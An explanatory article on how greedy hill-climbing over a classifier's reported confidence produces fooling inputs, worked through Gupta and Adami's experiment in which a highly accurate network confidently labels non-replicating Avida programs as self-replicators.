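# Greedy hill-climbing on a classifier's confidence: how it finds fooling inputs and what they show

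## Confidence, test accuracy and fooling inputs

Greedy hill-climbing on a classifier's confidence is a search method that builds an input which a machine-learning classifier assigns to a chosen category with near-certainty. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into "dog" and "cat" or web pages into "hate speech" and "harmless". Most classifiers also report a confidence between 0 and 1 for each category. The search starts from an arbitrary input, often a blank or random one, changes one small piece at a time, and keeps a change only if the confidence in the chosen category rises. The finished input often lacks the property the classifier was supposed to detect, in which case it is called a fooling input. Researchers use the search to find out how reliable a classifier's confidence is on inputs unlike the data its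 developers tested it on.

In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise self-replicating computer programs, each written as a string of nine letters, with each letter standing for one machine instruction. The network classified 99.97% of 7,236 held-out test strings correctly. They then ran the search against the network. One of the strings the search repeatedly ended on was yvwgwcwwb, which the network identifies as a self-replicator with a confidence of practically 1, although the program does not replicate.

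Both numbers are correct, and they are compatible. Seeing why takes some background on where each of them comes from.

### Logits and confidence

A classifier first reduces an input to a raw score called the logit. In logistic regression, the simplest case, the logit is a weighted sum in which each feature of the input (for instance, "the third letter is w") adds or subtracts a fixed amount learned in training. The last layer of a neural network computes the same kind of sum, but its features are numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. The logit can take any value, positive or negative.

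For a yes-or-no question, the sigmoid function squeezes the logit z into a confidence p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a logit of 4 gives 1 / (1 + 0.018) = 0.982. The curve flattens towards its ends, so p approaches 1 without reaching it. The logit for a given confidence is z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of 4.6, 0.999 to 6.9 and 0.9999 to 9.2. Each further nine adds 2.3 to the logit. A confidence that a computer prints as 1.0000 therefore corresponds to a logit of about 10 or more.

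With more than two categories there is one logit for each, and the softmax function turns them into confidences together:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_C))

where C is the number of categories. Suppose an image gets logits of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for fox. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the confidence in "dog" is 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.936. The confidences always sum to 1. This has an awkward consequence for a picture of a teapot, because softmax will share out the full amount among dog, cat and fox regardless. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes this as the closed-set assumption: the model implicitly treats its own categories as the only ones in the world.

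Neither formula depends on how often the classifier has been right. For example, we can divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "dog" from 0.936 to 0.736. The order of the categories stays the same for every input, so the classifier still makes exactly the same mistakes.

Whether 0.94 or 0.74 is the better number is an empirical question. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes at 0.9 are right. Ordinary training does not aim at this. Valdenegro-Toro explains that the usual training objective compares the confidence with a label of exactly 0 or 1, and so keeps pushing confidences towards the extremes. Developers can correct the scale afterwards, but calibration is still a property of a whole dataset, because a single prediction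 is either right or wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but its users cannot tell from that confidence which predictions are more likely to be right.

*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) notes that knowing that 70% of the predictions at confidence 0.7 are correct does not identify the 30% that will fail. This matters for hill-climbing because calibration describes an average over inputs collected in some ordinary way, whereas the search looks for inputs with high confidence, whatever the reason for it. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on its test data and still be wrong on every input the search finds.

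### What a test set measures

Developers usually split their labelled data into three parts. They fit the classifier's weights to the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and decide when to stop training, and keep the test set for a final check. Gupta and Adami divided the known replicators 80/10/10 and added an equal number of random non-replicators to each part. They counted a confidence above 0.5 as a "yes" and got the following results on the test set.

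| | Labelled "replicator" | Labelled "non-replicator" |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators | 3,618 (true positives) | 0 (false negatives) |
| Non-replicators | 2 (false positives) | 3,616 (true negatives) |

On these counts, the classifier's accuracy (the share of all labels that are correct) is 7,234 of 7,236, or 99.97%. Its precision (the share of "replicator" labels that are correct) is 3,618 of 3,620, or 99.94%. Its recall (the share of actual replicators that it catches) is 100%. Its false-positive rate (the share of non-replicators that it labels as replicators) is 2 of 3,618, or about 0.055%.

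Precision depends on the proportion of replicators, which was artificially high in the test set. Half of the test strings were replicators, compared with only 36,171 of the 5.43 trillion possible nine-letter strings (the alphabet has 26 instructions). If the false-positive rate of 0.055% held across the whole space, the classifier would label about 3 billion non-replicators as replicators, roughly 80,000 for every real one, despite its 99.97% accuracy on the balanced test set. This estimate is based on only two errors, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The counts also don't show how confident the network was in those two errors, only that its confidence exceeded 0.5.

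A test set is a good measure of how a classifier behaves on inputs drawn in the same way as its training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that machine-learning models are commonly built on the assumption that all inputs will be drawn this way, while in practice they receive many other kinds. An input drawn from a different source than the training data is called out-of-distribution. Neither the test score nor the classifier's confidence guarantees reliable behaviour on such an input.

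In a small experiment, Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it pictures from Fashion-MNIST, which contains only clothing, so no answer could be right. The network was more uncertain about a random garment than about a random digit roughly 97% of the time, but it still classified some garments as digits with very little uncertainty. Calibration also worsened in his reproduction of an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, where the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the test images were more severely corrupted. So confidence can be useful for ranking a batch of inputs but a poor guide to any one of them. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports evidence for the same conclusion and calls the softmax probability "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation".

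The term "out-of-distribution" does not quite fit the replicator case. Gupta and Adami describe the failure as one of out-of-distribution inputs, but they drew their non-replicators uniformly from the full space, so any non-replicating string, including yvwgwcwwb, could have been in the training set. They trained on about 29,000 non-replicators out of trillions, so the chance that a given fooling string was among them was around one in 190 million. Here "out-of-distribution" means a part of the space that the sample was far too small to cover, rather than one that the sampling rule excluded.

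### Adversarial examples and fooling inputs

Fooling inputs are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are better known. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gives an example of each. An adversarial example might be a photograph of a lion that a network classified correctly, but labels "library" after a change too slight for a person to notice. A fooling input might be an image of white-noise static that the network labels "lion" with 99.99% confidence, although a person can see nothing in it. Nguyen and colleagues evolved many such images and named them "fooling images". They are also called "rubbish class examples", which KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* defines as inputs that a model confidently puts in some class although they belong in none.

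An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to a real input x but that the classifier F labels differently, so F(x′) ≠ F(x). *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition. "Close" can mean, for instance, that only a few pixels differ or that no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The correct label for x′ is the same as for x, since a lion with invisible changes is still a lion. A fooling input has no such original, so anyone who claims to have found one has to establish separately that the target property is absent, by running the program or by asking people what they see in the picture. How convincing a fooling result is depends largely on how good that check is.

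*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) argues that fooling inputs are in some respects a more severe failure than adversarial examples, because the classifier becomes certain about images that are essentially empty, whereas an adversarial example began as a natural picture. That seems right about what the classifier has learned, but it is less clear that fooling inputs are more dangerous. A human reviewer could miss a tampered photograph but would notice a canvas of scattered dots, though plenty of systems have no human reviewer.

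Attacks of either sort also differ in how much access they need. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. White-box access to a neural network also includes its weights and gradients, and a gradient shows directly which small change to the input would raise a logit fastest. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can only submit queries, each of which sends one input and returns one output. Gupta and colleagues divide black-box attacks further, according to whether the output includes the confidences or just the winning label. Hill-climbing on confidence is black-box but needs the confidences, because the label alone would not distinguish a change that helps a little from one that does nothing.

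### Blind spots

A blind spot is a region of possible inputs where a classifier is confident but wrong and its test set does not reveal the errors. The idea is older than the work on fooling images. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) borrowed Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" for errors that a model makes with high confidence. They used "known unknowns" for cases where the model is unsure, which are comparatively easy to deal with because the low confidence flags them for a person to check.

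Attenberg and colleagues were motivated by the case of a classifier that finds hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain any. If the classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, an inspector who samples at random has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to search for such pages, with a reward of up to 50 cents that grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. For hate speech, 27% of the pages that people submitted were errors, against 9% in a conventional check that sampled evenly across confidence levels. In a quarter of the errors that the paid searchers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was benign. The errors also had enough in common to suggest that the model had missed whole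 areas rather than isolated pages.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, illustrate how such an area can arise. In their example, all the dogs in a training set are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, and a classifier that relies on it will confidently call every white dog a cat. A test set with the same colour pattern would not reveal the problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search for such errors by grouping similar inputs, asking a human to label a few from each group, and using more of the labelling budget on groups where errors had already turned up.

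Their method picks from a pool of existing inputs and needs a human label at every step to decide where to look next. Hill-climbing instead constructs its inputs from scratch and uses the classifier's own confidence to guide the search, so the independent check of the target property can wait until the search is over. However, unlike a real web page or a white dog, the inputs it constructs may be ones that nobody would ever meet in practice.

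## How greedy hill-climbing on confidence works

The search treats the classifier as a function p that takes a string s and returns p(s), the confidence that s has the target property. In the version that Gupta and Adami used on nine-letter programs, it goes like this:

1. Choose a starting string s, such as aaaaaaaaa or nine random letters, and query the classifier for p(s).
2. Pick one of the nine positions at random.
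3. Replace the letter there with a random different letter. Call the changed string s′.
4. Query the classifier once for p(s′).
5. If p(s′) > p(s), let s′ become the new s. Otherwise discard s′ and keep s.
6. Return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.
7. Check whether the final string has the target property without using the classifier, for example by running the program.

Steps 1 to 6 don't depend on what makes a program replicate, so the same loop works on pictures if a random pixel and colour value replace the position and letter. Gupta and colleagues produced their fooling images this way. The budget was 300 queries per program and 50,000 per picture.

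### Counting the possible changes

Two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one position (a Hamming distance of 1). A string of length L over an alphabet of A symbols has L(A − 1) neighbours, because each of the L positions can take A − 1 other symbols. A nine-letter string over a 26-letter alphabet therefore has 9 × 25 = 225 neighbours. These are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, yet nine changes are enough to turn any string into any other. However, the climb can only follow routes on which every change raises the confidence.

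A string is a local optimum if none of its neighbours has a higher confidence. Random proposals are an inefficient way to establish this because they repeat themselves. When k of the N neighbours are still untested, the next new one takes N/k queries on average, so testing all of them takes

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

queries. For N = 225 the sum in brackets is almost exactly 6, and the total is about 1,350. A run of 300 queries therefore cannot certify a local optimum. Even if the search spent all 300 on the same string, it would on average miss 59 of the 225 neighbours.

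Gupta and Adami describe the strings where their runs ended as fixed points. That is plausible for strings that many runs reached independently, but a single run doesn't establish it. For any one string, 225 queries would be enough to check every neighbour in order and find out. A string can be a fooling input without being a local optimum.

### A two-letter example

A small example shows how the climb can go wrong with a very accurate classifier. Suppose that strings consist of two letters from a 26-letter alphabet, and that only ab and ba have the target property. The classifier computes its logit by starting at −4, adding 4 for each a or b, and subtracting 4 for every other letter. A climb from cc might go as follows.

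| String | Logit | Confidence | Changes that raise it | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | −4 − 4 − 4 = −12 | 0.000006 | 4 of 50 | 12.5 queries |
| ca | −4 − 4 + 4 = −4 | 0.018 | 2 of 50 | 25 queries |
| aa | −4 + 4 + 4 = 4 | 0.982 | none | – |

From cc, changing either letter to a or b raises the confidence. From ca, only changing the first letter to a or b does. The whole climb takes 37.5 queries on average and ends on aa, ab, ba or bb with equal probability. Half of all climbs end on a false string, and the confidence doesn't distinguish these from the rest, because it is 0.982 for all four strings.

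The classifier is 99.7% accurate over all 676 strings. It recognises both true strings and misclassifies only 2 of the 674 negatives, so a tester who drew 100 negatives at random would have a 74% chance of seeing no error. The climb instead goes to the four strings that the classifier labels positive, two of which are actually negative. The relevant number is therefore the classifier's precision over the whole space, which is 50%, rather than its false-positive rate of 0.3%. In larger cases, precision predicts the climb's results less closely, because some high-confidence strings are easier to reach than others.

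More training would not fix this classifier. Its logit is a sum of one contribution per position, and aa and bb together use the same contributions as ab and ba together. The two pairs therefore have the same total logit, whatever the weights are. If both true strings have positive logits, at least one of the false strings does too.

### Starting points, proposals and budgets

In the two-letter example, the starting point doesn't affect the odds. In general, it affects which local optima the climb can reach, and if no neighbour of the starting point has a higher confidence, the climb stops immediately. A blank start, such as a uniform string or a black picture, is useful because any differences between it and the final input came from the search, so the experimenter can count how few changes were enough to produce a high confidence. Starting from a real positive would usually be pointless,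 since its confidence is already close to 1.

Step 3 proposes one random change and step 5 accepts any improvement, however small. The main alternative is to test every neighbour and move to the best, which Mitchell and Forrest call steepest-ascent hill-climbing in *Fitness Landscapes*. They also describe an intermediate version, next-ascent hill-climbing, which goes through the positions in order and takes the first improvement it finds. Steepest ascent takes the largest available gain at each step but needs far more queries to find it. With nine-letter strings, every step takes 225 queries, so a limit of 300 queries allows one step and a third of the next. In the two-letter example, steepest ascent from cc needs 100 queries for its two steps, compared with 37.5 for random proposals. With white-box access, gradients can replace most of these queries.

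The choice between steepest ascent and random proposals also affects where the climb ends. *First-improvement vs. Best-improvement Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes* (Ochoa, Verel and Tomassini, 2012) compares the two methods on artificial score functions over strings of 14 or 16 bits, short enough to examine every string. The local optima are the same under both, since they depend only on what counts as a neighbour. But steepest ascent leads from a given start to a single optimum, whereas random proposals can lead to several. On one fairly smooth set of 16-bit functions, random proposals could reach nearly 70% of all the optima from an average start. Repeated runs from the same start can therefore find different optima with random proposals but not with steepest ascent, at least if it breaks ties in a fixed way. In the two-letter example, breaking ties alphabetically would send every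 steepest-ascent climb from cc through ac to aa, and an experimenter who ran only that start would conclude that the climb always fails.

The word "greedy" is used in two ways. Ochoa and colleagues use it for taking the first improvement found, as the search described here does. Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, follow evolutionary biology, where a greedy walk always moves to the best neighbour and a walk that takes a random improvement is called random. They also give a baseline for walks with no pattern to follow. If every bit string of length L had an independent random score, a walk to the best neighbour would last only 1.7 steps on average for large L, and a walk of random improvements about ln L steps. A long, steady climb is therefore a sign that the scores of neighbouring strings are related, as they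 usually are in a trained classifier.

The query budget needed depends on the last few improvements, which are the slowest to find. If only one of 225 neighbours is better, finding it takes 225 queries on average. The number of queries also varies considerably between climbs. In the two-letter example, 40% of climbs are still unfinished after 37 queries, and about 3% after 100.

An experimenter can use the evaluation budget for one long run or several restarts. Mitchell and Forrest's steepest-ascent and next-ascent climbers restart from a new random string whenever they run out of improvements, and keep a list of the hilltops they find. Restarts raise the chance that at least one endpoint is genuine. In the two-letter example, at least one of four climbs ends at a true string 94% of the time, but telling which endpoints are genuine still takes an independent check. Measuring how often the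 climb fools the classifier requires restarts, because one run gives only one endpoint.

### Other acceptance rules

Gupta and Adami also ran their search with different versions of step 5 to test how much the results depend on accepting only improvements. The simplest comparison is a random walk, which uses the same kind of mutation but accepts every change, so any difference in results comes from the selection. In the two-letter example, a random walk from cc takes 187.5 queries on average to first reach one of the four high-confidence strings, five times as many as the greedy climb needs, and then usually moves away again. Gupta and Adami therefore recorded the highest confidence found in each run rather than the confidence of its final string, though the two are the same for the greedy climb.

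Between these extremes is the Metropolis rule, which accepts every change that leaves the score equal or higher, and accepts a change that lowers it by δ with probability

e^(−δ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature close to 0 the search almost never accepts a drop, and at a very high one it accepts nearly everything. The purpose is to let the search leave a local optimum by going down a little before it goes up again. Gupta and Adami kept the temperature fixed throughout but do not give its value, which makes their result for this rule hard to interpret.

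Unlike the greedy climb, the Metropolis rule depends on the scale of the score. Suppose T is 0.1 and the score is the confidence. Going from aa down to ca lowers the confidence by 0.964, and the search accepts about one such proposal in 15,000. Going from ca down to cc lowers it by only 0.018, and the search accepts that 84% of the time. Both moves lower the logit by 8, so a Metropolis search on the logit would accept them equally often. At this temperature, the search on confidence is nearly a random walk at low confidence, where guidance would help most, and nearly greedy at high confidence.

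Accepting drops may also be less useful for escaping local optima than one might expect. In *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023) analysed "cliff" functions, whose score rises steadily towards the best string except for one sudden drop. They proved that, even at the best possible temperature, the Metropolis algorithm is slower on most such functions than a simple climber that never accepts a drop but sometimes changes several bits at once. This is despite the functions seeming ideal for Metropolis, which needs to accept a drop only once. It is slower partly because it tends to step back up the cliff after stepping down.

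This suggests that when a climb gets stuck, changing two or three letters at once may work better than accepting lower confidence. But a nine-letter string has 22,500 possible two-letter changes, so finding a particular useful one would take a long time. Cliff functions are also artificial, and a trained classifier may behave differently.

The two remaining rules work on a population of strings rather than a single one. The search scores them all, selects some as parents, and mutates the parents to produce the next generation. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* defines truncation selection as sorting the strings by score and using only a fixed top fraction to fill the next generation. In tournament selection, the search repeatedly draws a small group at random and makes the best member a parent. SAS's *Genetic Algorithms*, a guide to the company's optimisation software,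 describes groups of two as the weakest form of this selection and groups of more than four or five as strong.

Gupta and Adami used populations of 30 strings over 10 generations, for a total of 300. Their truncation rule kept the top 20%, or six strings, so each would supply about five of the next 30. With tournaments of two, the best string would supply only about two, and the 25th-best would still supply one roughly every three generations. Tournaments therefore preserve more variety but concentrate the search less on high confidence. In Gupta and Adami's comparison, the greedy rule raised confidence fastest.

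### Flat regions

The climb relies on small differences in confidence, which are sometimes absent. Suppose a service hosting the two-letter classifier rounded its confidences to one decimal place. Then cc and all its neighbours would score 0.0, and a climb that requires a strict increase would never leave cc, although aa is only two changes away. A region where no single change affects the score is called a plateau.

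A common way to cross plateaus is to accept equal scores as well, so that step 5 requires only p(s′) ≥ p(s). The search then becomes a random walk on a plateau. In the rounded example, it would drift until it had a or b in both positions, which takes the same 187.5 queries as accepting everything. This is slow, but the search can otherwise stay stuck on the plateau forever. The drawback is that the search no longer settles at the top. Even without rounding, it would keep moving among aa, ab, ba and bb and spend half its time on the false ones, so the answer would depend on when the budget ran out.

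The difference can be very large on bigger problems. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tests climbers on 64-bit strings divided into eight blocks of eight. Only blocks made entirely of 1s add to the score, so a block with seven 1s scores no better than one with none. About 78% of random starting strings have no block with exactly seven 1s, so no single-bit change improves their score. Steepest-ascent and next-ascent climbers, which both require strict increases, never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations, even with restarts. A climber that proposed random changes and accepted equal scores found it after 6,179 evaluations on average. This is close to the 6,549 that Mitchell and colleagues predicted by multiplying the time for one block by the same kind of sum as in the neighbour count above.

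Some classifiers have plateaus of their own. A decision tree sorts inputs into a finite number of groups by their features and gives every input in a group the same score. Models that combine many trees therefore have what *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) describes as piecewise constant decision surfaces, on which many small changes have no effect. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) notes that searches that change one feature at a time easily get stuck on such models, because reaching a particular group may require changing several features together.

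Neural networks produce smoother scores, but those scores can still give hill-climbing little guidance. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* reports that hill-climbs and related searches recovered almost none of 16 memorised strings from three-layer networks trained on near-misses as negative examples. Accepting steps that leave the score unchanged would not necessarily help there, because steps that raise the score can lead away from the target.

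### Confidence that rounds to exactly 1

The other trap is that a high confidence can round to exactly 1. The sigmoid itself never reaches 1, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so once the logit z is large enough, adding e^(−z) to the 1 in the sigmoid's denominator no longer changes it. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026), the result is exactly 1 once the logit passes about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic, and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. At a logit of 5.5, the true confidence is only 0.996. Confidences near 0 don't have a comparable problem, because computers store numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. The 0.000006 for cc would be lost only if someone rounded it for display.

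Once p(s) is exactly 1, no change can satisfy p(s′) > p(s), so the climb stops even if the logit could go much higher. This does little harm if the aim is only to find a fooling input, since the confidence is already at its maximum. But it matters for claims about local optima, because the string where the climb stopped might be a real peak or just the first string it found whose confidence rounded to 1. A printed confidence of 1.0000 doesn't distinguish the two, because p(s) prints as 1.0000 well before it rounds to exactly 1 in the computation.

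The rounding can also hide large differences. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways, and the image classifier ResNet-50 labelled each version "radio" with a confidence of 1. The logits for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000. None of the 50,000 genuine images in their validation set produced a logit above about 52 for any class.

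The solution is to climb on the logit instead, if it is available. Nowak and Krug point out that walks that take a random improvement or the best one depend only on the order of the scores. For a yes-or-no classifier, the sigmoid preserves that order. Climbing on the logit therefore accepts and rejects exactly the same changes as climbing on the confidence until rounding makes different confidences equal, and it can continue after that.

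With more than two classes the raw logit of the target class is not a safe substitute, because a change can raise the other logits too. Take the picture with logits of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for fox. A change that took dog to 6 and cat to 6 would raise the dog logit but cut the confidence in "dog" from 0.936 to just under 0.5. The quantity that matches the confidence is what Barron and colleagues call the logit margin:

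m = z_t − ln(sum of e^(z_j) over all other classes j)

where z_t is the logit of the target class. For the original picture, m = 5 − ln(e^2 + e^1) = 2.69, and applying the sigmoid to 2.69 gives back 0.936. The margin rises exactly when the true confidence does, and it keeps rising after the computed confidence has stuck at 1.

An experimenter with only black-box access may still be able to recover m if the classifier reports unrounded confidences for all its classes. The confidences for the other classes remain accurate long after the target's has rounded to 1. Their sum is then almost exactly e^(−m), so the climb can continue by accepting changes that reduce this sum.

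Gradient-based searches run into the same limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) examined defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect classifiers against adversarial examples. It found that several earlier attacks failed on distilled networks because the logits were so large that the gradients of the softmax output rounded to 0. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax made the gradients usable again.

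## A test with every true positive known: self-replicating programs in Avida

Step 7 of the search, the independent check of the target property, is usually the hardest. For example, people have to judge whether a picture shows a lion, and checking whether a molecule works requires a laboratory. Gupta and Adami chose a problem where they could check each input by looking it up in a list. Their inputs are programs of nine instructions, and an earlier project had run every possible one and listed those that replicate.

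### Avida and the list of replicators

Avida is software that researchers use to study evolution. Short computer programs run on a simulated processor, where they copy themselves, mutate as they do so and compete for processor time. Adami devised Avida in 1993, according to Cooper (2026) in *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?*

*Extracting Structure and Function from Complex Systems Using Information-Theoretic Tools* (Nitash C G, 2022) reports that every replicator of eight instructions contains h-alloc (w), which reserves memory for an offspring; h-copy (v), which copies an instruction into it; and h-divide (x), which splits the offspring off. The other instructions vary, but the replicators fall into two families. About three quarters contain b, f and g, typically in the pairs fg and gb. The other quarter contain c, h and r, typically in the pairs hc and rc. No replicator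 of eight instructions combines motifs from both families, but some replicators of nine instructions do.

Replicators are extremely rare. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports none among the seven-instruction programs and 914 among the 209 billion eight-instruction programs. In *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map*, C G and Adami (2021) tested all 5.43 trillion nine-instruction programs and found 36,171 replicators, about one in 150 million.

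C G describes testing the eight-letter programs with Avida's Analyze Mode, which runs each program in isolation, follows it through its life cycle and records whether it reproduces. A program counts as a replicator if it can found a growing colony when there are no mutations. It doesn't have to copy itself exactly, as long as the variants it produces can keep the colony going. Gupta and Adami compare this to how a microbiologist checks whether bacteria are viable by seeing whether they grow in a dish.

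Cooper writes that Adami and Gupta spent three months on a thousand parallel machines asking an AI which Avida programs were alive. That time was almost certainly spent enumerating the nine-letter programs, for which C G gives 3 to 4 months on a cluster. This is plausible, because a thousand machines working for 90 days would each have to test about 700 programs per second. The main fooling experiment needed only 468,000 evaluations of a small neural network, which one ordinary computer could do in a few minutes.

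The replicators are also clustered. Avida's code is circular, so C G and Adami counted programs that are rotations of each other as one, which left 30,547 replicators. These form 84 clusters, and single-letter changes lead from any replicator in a cluster to any other in it. The largest cluster has 27,753 members, or 91% of the total (C G and Adami say 94%, which doesn't match their counts). The best-connected replicator has 74 other replicators among its 225 neighbours, and the most isolated has none.

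### An easy test set

Gupta and Adami's main classifier is a multi-layer perceptron, a plain neural network in which each layer feeds the next. It represents each of the nine letters in a string as 32 numbers that it learns in training, joins these numbers into one list, and passes them through hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. The network has about 280,000 adjustable weights. They trained it with 10 passes through 57,872 strings in batches of 8,192, so the weights changed only about 80 times.

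The test loss puts an upper limit on the network's confidence in its two test errors, both false positives. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the confidence the network assigned to the correct label. It was 0.00088, or about 6.4 in total over the 7,236 test strings. A single false positive with a confidence of 0.9999 would have added 9.2. So neither error reached 0.9999, and the test set contained no example of the near-certain mistakes found later by hill-climbing.

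Both the replicators and the non-replicators in the test set were easy to classify. Gupta and Adami split the replicators at random, and because replicators cluster, many of those in the test set must have differed by one letter from a program in the training set. The non-replicators were random strings, which are rarely close to a replicator. Each replicator has 225 one-letter neighbours, so at most 8.1 million strings, or 1.5 in a million, are that close to one. The roughly 29,000 non-replicators in the training set probably included none of these strings, and on average no more than about four within two letters of a replicator.

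The earlier paper *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (Adami and C G, 2021) used the same 36,171 replicators to build simple scores from how often each letter occurs at each position, or how often combinations of two, three or four letters occur together. All the scores separated replicators from random strings almost perfectly, even when built from only 36 replicators. Non-replicators one or two letters away from a replicator were much harder to separate. Their single-letter scores overlapped heavily with those of real replicators, and the overlap almost disappeared only when the score used combinations of four letters and the full list of replicators. A network can therefore score 99.97% against random strings without learning which combinations of instructions make a program work.

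### The climbs

Half of the 1,560 runs started from the 26 uniform strings, aaaaaaaaa to zzzzzzzzz, and the other half from random strings. Each run had 300 queries. Mean confidence rose as follows.

| Queries | Uniform starts (780 runs) | Random starts (780 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1375 | 0.0000 |
| 25 | 0.3409 | 0.3203 |
| 50 | 0.7685 | 0.8266 |
| 75 | 0.9532 | 0.9708 |
| 100 | 0.9973 | 0.9972 |
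| 125 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
| 150 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

Every run had reached a confidence of at least 0.96 by query 150, because a mean over 780 runs rounds to 1.0000 only if their combined shortfall from 1 is at most 0.04. None of the 1,560 runs ended on a real replicator.

The network's mean confidence on the 26 uniform strings was 0.1375 before the search changed anything. That would be the mean if three or four of them scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0. None of them can replicate, because a program that repeats a single instruction cannot both copy and divide. The network seems to have already been wrong about a few of the simplest possible inputs.

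The search makes more queries than changes to the program because it discards most of its proposals. Adami told Cooper that the classifier becomes perfectly confident "within about 15 changes or so". If that takes around 150 queries, the search accepts about one proposal in ten. Some press reports mistook the number of queries for the number of changes. Popular Science's *AI labels a lot of stuff as alien life* (2026) refers to 150 "tiny shifts" in the code, and Gough's *Artificial Intelligence is Easily Fooled in the Search for Life* (2026) refers to 150 "tweaks". Smith's university release, *It’s disturbingly easy to trick AI into seeing aliens* (2026), correctly refers to 150 tries.

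Fifteen changes are still a lot for a string with nine positions. Some positions must change more than once, and the final program may share no letters with the first. The climb is therefore quite unlike an adversarial attack that disguises an input by altering it slightly, and Smith's description of the changes as "just a few tweaks" makes the two sound more alike than they are.

### Other networks and classifiers

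Gupta and Adami then repeated the experiment with nine other classifiers, keeping the training data and the greedy search the same. Three were variants of the reference network: one used a different activation function, ReLU, to transform each unit's output, one was smaller, and one was larger. Of the other six, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) use weighted sums of the letters at each position. The transformer and the convolutional network are neural networks with other layouts, and XGB and the random forest combine many decision trees.

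In the table below, confidence is the highest value found in each run, averaged over all runs. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the string with the highest confidence was a real replicator.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Confidence, uniform starts | Confidence, random starts | Real replicators, uniform | Real replicators, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
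| ReLU network | 99.93% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.13% | 0.26% |
| Smaller network | 99.94% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 2.82% | 3.85% |
| Larger network | 99.96% | 92.31% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Logistic regression | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Linear SVM | 99.90% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Transformer | 99.90% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Convolutional network | 99.97% | 76.55% | 100.00% | 0.51% | 1.03% |
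| XGB | 99.94% | 96.64% | 96.64% | 3.08% | 3.59% |
| Random forest | 99.90% | 40.76% | 74.53% | 12.69% | 26.03% |

The convolutional network misclassified two test strings, and the least accurate classifiers misclassified seven. These small differences in accuracy barely indicated how differently the classifiers would respond to the search.

The most informative comparison is with logistic regression, which cannot represent interactions between instructions but does as well as the reference network on the test set. A classifier can evidently do this well on the test without modeling how the instructions work together.

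The larger network's 92.31% equals 24/26, which would be the mean if the climb succeeded from 24 of the uniform strings and made no progress from the other two. This explanation is inferred from the number, since Gupta and Adami don't report results for individual starts. If it is right, and all 30 repeats used the same trained network, the repeats made 9,000 proposals from each of the two strings and almost certainly tried all 225 neighbours. Both strings would then be local optima with confidence near 0, and starting elsewhere would be enough to avoid getting stuck, as the 100% from random starts suggests.

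The random forest looks like the most robust classifier, but part of its low confidence may come from the search getting stuck on the plateaus of a tree-based score. A search that accepts equal scores might reach considerably higher confidence. The forest's confidence was also far from reliable where the climb made progress. Even if every real replicator scored 100%, the non-replicators must have averaged at least 32% from uniform starts and 66% from random ones to produce the means in the table.

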